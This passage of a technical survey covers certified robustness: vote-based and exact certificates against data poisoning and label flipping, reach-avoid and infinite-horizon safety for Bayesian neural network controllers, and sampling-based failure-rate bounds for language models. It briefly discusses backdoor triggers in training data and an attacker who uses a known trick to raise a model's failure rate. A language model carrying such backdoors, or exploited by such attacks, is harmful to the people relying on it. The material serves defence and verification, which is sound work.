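*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) avoids analysing the training run by dividing the training set into many parts, training one network on each, and combining their predictions by vote. Each example is assigned to a part using only the example itself. For images, the part is given by the remainder when the sum of the pixel values is divided by the number of parts. Adding or removing an example therefore changes only one part, and so at most one vote.

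The certificate follows from counting. If one network switches from the winning class to the runner-up, the winner loses a vote and the runner-up gains one, so the lead shrinks by two. Let n_c be the winner's votes and n_r the runner-up's. The answer cannot change after at most

(n_c − n_r)/2

additions or removals, rounded down. If ties go to the runner-up, n_r counts as one higher. For example, if 700 of 1,100 networks vote for "three" and 400 for "eight", and ties go to the smaller digit, the answer is safe against 150 changes. At 150, the vote is tied at 550 each and "three" still wins. Altering an image counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another, possibly in a different part.

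If the attacker can alter only labels, every network can safely learn from all the images without their labels, and use the labels from its own part of the data. This makes the networks more accurate. A flipped label can change only one vote, as long as the data is divided without using the labels.

The table gives the number of changes against which Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images.

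| Data | Images added or removed | Labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | over 500 | over 600 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | over 300 |
| German traffic signs | 20 | 176 |

These certificates hold with certainty and apply to any kind of network, since the proof uses only the networks' votes. They are also much stronger than the interval method's. Sosnin and colleagues compared the two on MNIST with flipped labels and found no setting in which the interval method did better.

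The voting method needs many networks, each trained on little data. The vote in that comparison used 3,000 networks, with about 20 labelled images for each. Training them took about 20 hours, compared with a few seconds for the interval method. Splitting the data into fewer parts would make each network more accurate but would also lower the maximum number of changes the certificate could cover, because even a unanimous vote among 1,000 networks is safe against at most 500 changes.

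*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that this trade-off is hard to avoid. It conjectures a limit on how much poisoning any method can withstand. If the conjecture is true, the vote comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided the individual networks learn from as few examples as possible. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds that the vote protects against backdoors, which are hidden patterns that trigger an error at test time. This assumes that the pattern does not affect a network trained on clean data.

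### Exact certificates for very wide networks

The counting argument assumes that a single altered example can change a network's vote. Most networks are less sensitive than that, so the certificate usually understates how many altered examples the ensemble can tolerate. Sabanayagam and colleagues compute the exact effect of flipped labels, but only for infinitely wide networks.

Training such a network with a suitable penalty gives the same result as training a support vector machine, a classifier that adds up contributions from the training examples. With labels of +1 and −1, its answer at a test input t is the sign of

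α_1 y_1 Q(t, 1) + … + α_m y_m Q(t, m).

Here y_i is the label of example i, and Q(t, i) measures how similar the network's gradients are at t and at example i. Training sets each weight α_i to a value between 0 and a limit C.

Flipping a label changes y_i directly, and it also changes the α_i because training depends on the labels. Sabanayagam and colleagues replace the training problem with the equations that its solution must satisfy, so an optimiser can search over the labels and the α_i together. It either finds a set of flips that changes the answer or proves that there is none.

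They applied this to graph neural networks, which classify the members of a network, such as a set of linked documents. On a small social network, flipping one label halved the accuracy of a standard model. They also certified whole test sets at once, which gives a more realistic figure than certifying each input separately, because the attacker has to choose one set of flips for all the inputs. As the number of flips increased, accuracy under the worst attack often stopped falling over a middle range, which they had not expected.

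This search is practical only for a few hundred labelled examples. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) gives a shortcut for when C is small enough. Every α_i then equals C whatever the labels are, so the model's prediction is the sign of the sum of y_i Q(t, i). The attacker does best by first flipping the labels that contribute most to that prediction.

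Suppose five examples contribute 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2, for a total of 1.6. Flipping the first label turns 0.6 into −0.6 and lowers the total to 0.4. Flipping the second label as well lowers the total to −0.6, which changes the answer. The exact certificate therefore covers one flip.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also used these results to improve the vote. If ten networks all agree, an attacker must change at least five votes. The counting argument assumes that one flipped label can change a vote, so it can certify at most five flips. But if each network withstands 39 flips, the attacker needs at least 200. On CIFAR-10, dividing the training data into ten parts gave a median certificate of 219 flips, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts. On MNIST, 12 parts gave 356 and 1,200 parts gave 82. Without any division, a single model could still certify some CIFAR-10 images against 1,000 flips,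 or 2% of the labels.

These results come from simple models. The CIFAR-10 model had a single hidden layer with no nonlinear activation, and its inputs were features that another network had learned from the unlabelled images. A small C also reduces accuracy somewhat.

For a real network, the guarantee is approximate. If the narrowest layer has w units, the network's output differs from the support vector machine's by at most a constant times ln w/√w, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially as w grows. The factor ln w/√w falls slowly, from 0.22 for 1,000 units to 0.014 for a million. The probability is over the random initial weights, so for a wide enough network the certificate covers nearly all initializations.

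### Training again with another seed

The other certificates cover only one seed. The interval method assumes fixed initial weights and a fixed order of examples. Levine and Feizi fix the seed for each network in the vote, because otherwise a network's vote could change even if its data did not.

Sosnin and colleagues note in *Abstract Gradient Training* that their method could allow for other starting points, but this would take more computation and give looser bounds. In the one-weight example, two runs that start 2 apart are 0.02 apart after 20 steps, because training pulls both towards the same value. The interval method's bound on that gap would instead grow by a factor of 1.2 at each step, from 2 to 77.

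Sampling avoids this problem. Each training run with a fresh seed is one random sample, and a deterministic verifier decides whether the resulting network is a success or a failure. The user has to define failure beforehand, for example as not being locally robust at a certain input. By the zero-failure rule, 20 runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%.

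One failure in 20 runs would raise this limit to 21.6%. Getting below 5% takes 59 clean runs, and getting below 1% takes 299. If one run takes a day on one machine, 299 runs take 299 machine-days before any verification. The checker can reuse the same runs for many inputs, but the confidence applies to each input separately. To cover 100 inputs together with 95% confidence, the checker can divide the 5% error probability among them, which raises the limit from 20 clean runs to 31.6% per input.

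A few training runs give only a rough estimate of the average result over all seeds. Le and Cao trained ten MNIST networks, and from their results, the usual 95% confidence interval for the average share of images with a robustness proof is about 34% to 75%.

A failure rate over repeated training runs describes the training procedure, not the deployed network. If 5% of runs fail, a verifier can check directly whether the deployed network is one of the failures, without retraining. If the engineers trained 20 networks and kept the best, the deployed network is also not a typical result of the procedure.

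The failure rate is more useful to someone who has to choose a training method or will retrain often. With weekly retraining and a failure rate of 1%, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 41%. Keeping that chance below 5% requires a failure rate of at most about 0.1%, and demonstrating such a rate takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Verifying each new network before release would take far less work.

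Sampling can also extend a poisoning certificate to other seeds. If the interval method certifies the same answer against k changes in each of 20 runs, then with 95% confidence it would certify that answer for at least 86.1% of seeds. The answer must be the same in every run because different seeds could give different answers that are each stable.

### Worst cases, frequencies and plausibility

P_safe answers yet another question, and it depends on different assumptions.

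| Statement | Assumptions | Question |
|---|---|---|
| No k changes to the data alter this answer | At most k changes of the allowed kind, usually with a fixed seed | Could poisoning or labelling errors have determined the answer? |
| At most 13.9% of runs fail | Independent seeds, with the same data and procedure | How often will training produce a bad network? |
| P_safe is 0.95 | Correct data, prior and likelihood, and an accurate posterior | Given the data, how plausible are the weights that make the network robust? |

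Suppose an annotator mislabels 50 of 10,000 examples. P_safe can then be close to 1 for a wrong answer, and retraining twenty times on the same labels would probably repeat the mistake. A certificate for k = 50 would show that the bad labels did not cause the answer, even if nobody knew which labels were bad. If no such certificate exists, the answer may still be right.

For an input far from all the training data, a poisoning certificate can mislead just as a local robustness proof can, because training with another seed might give a different answer that is equally stable. Repeated runs would reveal the disagreement if both answers are common. A posterior could also reveal it, and would weight the two answers by how well they fit the data and the prior rather than by how often training finds them. This is an advantage only if the prior is reasonable and the approximate posterior includes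 networks that give each answer. A variational posterior centred on one trained network may miss the second answer even when a few extra training runs would find it.

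## Do the methods extend to decisions over many steps and to large language models?

The guarantees so far cover a single prediction. A robot's controller makes many decisions a second, and each one affects what the robot encounters next. A language model writes its answer one token at a time. Even a low risk per step can add up. If each step is safe with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the probability that 100 steps are all safe is about 0.37.

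### Reaching a goal without entering an unsafe state

A BNN can learn to predict a physical system's next state from its current state, such as a position and a velocity, and the controller's action. Feeding each prediction back into the BNN produces a path over many steps. *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021) bounds the reach-avoid probability, which is the probability that this path reaches a goal region within N steps without first entering an unsafe state. This is the "until" property of probabilistic model checking, with the limit measured in steps instead of time.

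The calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. Let V_k(x) be the probability of success from state x at step k. V_k is 1 in the goal and 0 in unsafe states. In other states V_N is 0, because no steps remain, and for earlier steps

V_k(x) = E[V_(k+1)(x′)],

where x′ is the random next state. The average is over the weights of the BNN and over normally distributed noise in the motion. Nobody can compute it exactly, so Wicker and colleagues divide the states into small cells and calculate a lower bound for each cell. They use boxes of weights, as in their bounds on P_safe, and prove that every network in a box moves every state in the cell to cells with a high enough bound at the next step.

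Suppose the map has two safe cells, A and B, and a goal. From B, networks with at least 90% of the posterior probability move the robot to the goal in one step. From A, networks with at least 80% move it to B, and networks with at least 10% move it to the goal. With one step left, the bounds are 0.9 for B and 0.1 for A. With two steps left, the bound for A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82. The published algorithm uses a simpler sum with one threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, it adds the probabilities of all networks that lead to a cell with a bound of at least 0.9, which gives 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. It then multiplies this total by the threshold to get 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

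The bound also has to allow for noise. For each state variable, the algorithm uses a range that contains the noise 99% of the time, and counts anything outside it as failure. With four state variables, this multiplies the bound by 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96 at every step, so a state ten steps from the goal cannot have a bound above 0.67, even if the robot always succeeds.

The same backward calculation can improve the controller. In *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023), the program tries 100 actions in each cell and keeps the one with the highest bound. The table shows results before and after such improvements. The first three rows, from the 2021 paper, give the bound averaged over starting states near the goal. The other rows, from the 2023 paper, give the bound averaged over the whole map for a point mass moving around obstacles.

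| Task | Success in simulation | Average lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Puck, no obstacles | 0.74 → 0.99 | 0.44 → 0.96 |
| Car, zigzag course | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.79 → 0.86 |
| Hovercraft, no obstacles | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.67 → 0.97 |
| Point mass, one obstacle | 0.79 → 0.94 | 0.21 → 0.79 |
| Point mass, three obstacles | 0.81 → 0.94 | 0.19 → 0.60 |
| Point mass, zigzag course | 0.82 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.71 |

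The simulated figures in the first three rows come from 100 runs each. If all 100 runs succeed, the success probability is above 0.97 with 95% confidence, which is about as high as the best certified bound for the hovercraft. Simulation takes much less computation, but its result is an average over the starting states drawn, whereas the certified bound covers every starting state in a cell.

Some of the 2023 averages are hard to reconcile with the noise allowance. With one obstacle, the improved controller had a bound above zero in 80.8% of the states, and the bound averaged 0.789 over all states, so it averaged 0.98 over the certified states, those where it was above zero. The formula gives a bound of at most 0.96 for any state outside the goal. Either a large share of the certified states were already in the goal, or the program did not apply the allowance as described. The method also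 takes its weight boxes from the 2020 work in which Batten and colleagues found a programming error, which is another reason to check these figures independently.

The guarantee also depends on the choice of approximate posterior. For the original controller with one obstacle, the average bound was 0.40 with variational inference and 0.21 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Wicker and colleagues attribute the difference to variational inference's tendency to underestimate uncertainty. In this case, its posterior was five to ten times less uncertain than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's. A model can therefore have a stronger guarantee because it underestimates its uncertainty.

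The number of cells limits the method most. If each of n state variables is divided into m slices, there are m^n cells to check at every step. Ten slices give 10,000 cells for four variables and 10^25 for 25. The 2021 paper analyses a simulated car with 25 state variables, but only over a single step and only for whether the car moves away from the goal. With four variables and 50 steps, certification took six hours on 90 processor cores.

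### Drawing the weights once or at every step

These calculations sample new BNN weights at every step. Wicker and colleagues follow common practice in doing this, and it makes the calculation possible because the future then depends only on the current state. But a real vehicle obeys the same physics throughout a journey. If the training data leave those physics uncertain, the uncertainty is about one fixed set of weights, and sampling weights once per journey can give a very different answer from sampling them at every step.

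Suppose two networks are equally likely. One predicts that a vehicle drifts one unit to the left at each step, the other that it drifts one unit to the right, and the road ends ten units away on either side. If one network is drawn at random and used for the whole journey, the vehicle always leaves the road after ten steps. If a network is drawn again at each step, the drifts mostly cancel, and the vehicle leaves the road within ten steps only if all ten draws agree, which has probability 2/1,024, or about 0.2%.

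Drawing one network for the whole run can also give a higher chance of survival than drawing a new one at each step. If 10% of the networks predict a crash at every step and the rest never do, the chance of surviving 50 steps is 90% with a single draw and 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, with a new draw at each step.

A reach-avoid bound computed with a new network drawn at every step is therefore not the many-step version of P_safe, and it can be too high or too low for the real system. Sampling easily handles the case where one network is kept for the whole journey. The checker draws a network, simulates the journey with it, records success or failure, and repeats with a new network.

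### Safety without a time limit

In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) aim to guarantee safety at all times. They use a BNN as the controller and assume that the physics are known exactly. A Gaussian posterior allows arbitrarily extreme weights, so a controller that keeps drawing new weights usually has some chance of an unsafe action at each step. If that chance is one in a million and the controller acts ten times a second, the first unsafe action comes after about 28 hours on average.

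They solve this by allowing only weights inside a box around the mean weights, and then try to prove that no sequence of draws from the box can lead to an unsafe state. The proof uses an invariant, a set of states that the system cannot leave and that contains every starting state but no unsafe state. To show that the system never leaves the set, the proof only has to examine one step.

To find an invariant, the program trains a second, ordinary network g and takes the set where g(x) ≥ 0 as its candidate. An exact optimiser then searches for a counterexample, such as a state inside the set from which some allowed controller leads outside. If the optimiser finds one, the program adds it to the training data for g and repeats the process. If it finds none, the proof is complete. The controller must reject any weights outside the box. The proof covers both drawing the weights once for the whole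 run and redrawing them at every step.

Lechner and colleagues tested this on an unstable linear system, an inverted pendulum and a collision-avoidance task, with two or three state variables each. When only the later layers were Bayesian, the largest box they could prove safe extended two standard deviations on either side of the mean in all three tasks. When every layer was Bayesian, it extended 1.5 standard deviations for the pendulum and collision avoidance, and 0.5 for the linear system. The searches took between 40 seconds and 15 minutes.

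Rejecting weights changes the BNN and can remove most of the uncertainty that its posterior was meant to represent. Clipping a normal distribution at two standard deviations reduces its spread by 12%, but clipping it at half a standard deviation reduces the spread by 72%. The method also requires physics without random disturbances, and the experiments used piecewise linear equations of motion. If the search runs out of time, the program returns "unsafe", although it has only failed to find a proof of safety.

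Lechner and colleagues argue that sampling cannot replace such a proof, because every simulation has to stop and because a 99.9% guarantee is too weak for millions of vehicles. The first reason is decisive when the guarantee has to cover unlimited time. The strength of the second depends on the number of samples and on how long each vehicle is in use.

### Simulating the controller

Many real tasks, such as driving through a junction, have a natural time limit, which makes them well suited to statistical model checking. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, applied it to a BNN that steers a car in the CARLA driving simulator. The network receives a small greyscale camera image and outputs a steering angle. Each simulated drive counts as a success if the car stays within the safety boundaries.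 They chose the number of drives with the Chernoff–Hoeffding rule, which requires 738 to estimate the success probability with an error of at most 0.05 at 95% confidence.

In one test, the car had to enter a roundabout and take the first exit. The training data all came from clear weather at noon, but the test included other conditions. Across all weather conditions, the estimated probability of a safe drive was 0.91 with variational inference, 0.77 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.58 with Monte Carlo dropout, each to within 0.05. Dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training weather, but it failed badly in rain. Its estimate was 0.87 before the team included rain.

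The estimates 0.87 and 0.58 are for the same controller and differ only in the mix of weather, which the tester chooses. The guarantee applies to the simulator and does not establish how closely the simulator resembles a real road.

Michelmore and colleagues also used the posterior while the car was driving, to estimate at each moment what share of the sampled networks would steer close to the chosen angle. This can reveal when averaging the networks is dangerous. For example, if half would pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average steers straight into it. In the test, the car slowed down and alerted the driver when agreement fell below 70%, and braked and handed over control when it fell below 60%. A separate measure of uncertainty could also slow it down. With a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead and unfamiliar conditions, this raised the estimated probability of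 avoiding a collision from 0.00 to 0.90. In familiar conditions, the car remained safe and never asked the driver to take over.

Such checks once required a formal model of the task. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes an earlier method, deep statistical model checking, in which a neural network chooses the actions in a Markov decision process written in a modelling language. *PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The tool works with any task that uses Gymnasium, a standard programming interface for training and testing agents, and only needs to run the task and observe the results. It automatically selects a method for the confidence intervals, which should prevent some of the mistakes identified in the survey that found unsound default intervals in many model checkers. It can sample either until the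 results are precise enough or until a budget runs out.

### What limits the size of the model

A method's need for access to the model largely determines how far it can scale.

| Method | What the checker needs | What limits it most |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes of weights, BNN-DP | The distribution of every weight | Number of weights and layers |
| Sampled networks with a deterministic verifier | The weights of each sampled network | Time per verification |
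| Sampled inputs, randomised smoothing, simulated runs | Outputs only | Rarity of failures and time per run |

In 2023, Kwiatkowska and Zhang wrote that certification takes a lot of computation and recommended it for safety- or security-critical uses. Progress on guaranteed bounds for BNNs has since been modest. In Batten and colleagues' 2024 tests, the largest fully Bayesian network with a bound above zero had about 670,000 weights, compared with billions in large language models.

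Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks*, replaced bound propagation with sampling. They draw inputs and weights at random, run the networks, and enclose the observed outputs in a shape with L flat sides. With confidence 1 − β, at most a share ε of all outputs lies outside the shape if the number of independent samples is at least

1.58 × (ln(1/β) + n + L)/ε,

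where n is the number of outputs. For ten outputs, 20 sides, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, this is about 5,800 samples. The number of weights does not appear in the formula, so the method could in principle be used on much larger networks.

The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee. Because the inputs are random, the method can miss a small region of adversarial examples, as any random-input method can. The formula also requires independent outputs, but outputs from the same sampled network on different inputs are not independent. In the bound on the average of the worst cases, one error term shrinks so slowly that, with ten outputs, halving it takes 1,024 times as many samples. Since the final score is a single number per sample, the DKW inequality could bound the same average without this slowdown.

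### Sampling a language model's answers

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Local robustness is a poor fit for these models because there is no obvious radius around a question and many different answers can be acceptable. Most certificates for language models therefore bound how often the model fails on random prompts.

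The user first defines a distribution over prompts. *Lumos* (2025), a framework for specifying such distributions, gives a medical example. A program picks a random drug from a database that links drugs to diseases, then picks one disease the drug treats and one for which doctors should not prescribe it. It inserts both diseases into a fixed question that asks for the drug, adds three wrong answers to the right one and shuffles them. The program can generate a very large number of questions this way, each with a known right answer. *Lumos* also includes specifications for privacy and for counterfactual bias, in which answers change when only the group of people mentioned in the prompt changes.

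The checker then samples prompts, runs the model on each and counts the failures. If 10 of 50 answers are wrong, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the failure rate is 10% to 34%, regardless of the model's size. The choice of interval matters with so few samples, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals based on the normal approximation for test sets with fewer than a few hundred questions.

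Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, certify whole conversations. They arrange possible user messages in a graph and generate a conversation by a random walk along its edges, so the sequence of messages is a Markov process. A conversation fails if the model gives a catastrophic response. They certify a lower bound on the failure rate, which can establish danger but not safety. For the worst model, this bound was as high as 70%, meaning that, with high confidence, at least 70% of conversations from that distribution fail.

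A claim of safety requires the upper end of the confidence interval for the failure rate to be low. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a case in which no sampled answer was harmful, so the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval was zero. The upper end depends on the number of samples. If about 3,000 sampled answers are all harmless, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. A service with a million conversations a day could still have almost 1,000 failures a day.

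Another way to certify a conversation is to bound the risk of each turn. If a model stays safe in every turn with probability at least 0.95, whatever came before, it stays safe for 20 turns with probability at least 0.95^20, or about 0.36. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) groups similar stages of a conversation into modes. It bounds the safety of staying in each mode and of moving between modes, then finds the worst path through them. The resulting bound was about twice as high as the one from multiplying per-turn probabilities. In tests on six models, measured safety was higher than the certified bounds.

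### Computing the probability from the tokens

Numerical model checking is also possible if the checker has access to the language model's next-token probabilities. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) turns the model's possible answers to one prompt into a Markov chain, where each state is a partial answer and each transition adds a token. Because every token makes the answer longer, the chain has no loops, so a single backward pass through the chain gives the probability of any outcome.

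The program follows only tokens with a probability of at least 0.5%, drops any partial answer whose total probability falls below 0.01%, and keeps track of how much probability it has dropped. If 88% of the probability leads to answers that meet a requirement, 5% leads to answers that do not, and 7% was dropped, the true probability of meeting the requirement is between 88% and 95%. This interval has no sampling error, and exploring more of the dropped answers narrows it.

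The main example is a small GPT-2-type model, with four layers and a vocabulary of 53 tokens, that plans how to manufacture a part. There are only 7,840 possible parts, few enough to check the model on every part outside its training and validation sets. One version, trained on 15% of the data, was right on every test part when it always chose the most probable token. Its test accuracy therefore could not show that it still gave over 9% of its probability to other answers, which a program that samples tokens from the model's probabilities would sometimes produce.

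Spieker and colleagues also checked a model that writes chemical formulas and has a vocabulary about 50 times as large. Long free text is much harder to check. If each token has probability 0.9, the probability of the whole text falls below the 0.01% limit after 88 tokens, so the program would drop almost every text and return an interval close to 0% to 100%. Lowering the limit would help little, because the number of plausible texts grows exponentially with their length.

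Sampling still works for systems that include language-model agents, but each run is slow. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) added a language model to one agent in a simulation and estimated the share of happy agents over 60 steps. The statistical model checker, MultiVeStA, stopped after 20 runs, when its 95% interval was at most 0.1 wide. Those runs took about two and a half hours, compared with two seconds without the language model. With MultiVeStA's default stopping rule, the interval can contain the true value less than 95% of the time. The Chernoff–Hoeffding rule would need 738 runs, or nearly four days, to reach the same width at each step.

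### The prompt distribution and the training

A sampling certificate for a language model depends on the distribution of prompts. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of ordinary prompts and on 60% of prompts that contain a certain trick. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trick, the overall failure rate is about 0.106%, and a certificate could correctly put it below 0.2%. Someone who knows the trick can use it in every prompt and make the model fail 60% of the time.

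A distribution made of known attacks is more informative about attackers, but it still represents only one way of choosing messages. A real attacker reads each answer before writing the next message. In model checking terms, the attacker's messages are unresolved choices, and a random walk over a graph of messages is one strategy for making them. A low failure rate under that strategy does not bound the failure rate under a better one, though a high rate is still a warning.

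The certificate also depends on the person or program that decides which answers are failures. If a program flags only 80% of the harmful answers and never flags a harmless one, a certificate that at most 1% of answers are flagged allows up to 1.25% to be harmful.

These certificates usually ignore uncertainty from training as well. The randomness comes from the prompts and token sampling, while the weights stay fixed. That is enough for someone who wants to know how often this particular model fails on the stated distribution. But the certificate does not carry over to the next version, and it does not show whether the same training data could have produced a model that behaves differently. Sampling from a posterior or repeating the training would help answer that last question, but few organisations could afford to train a large language model even 20 times for this.
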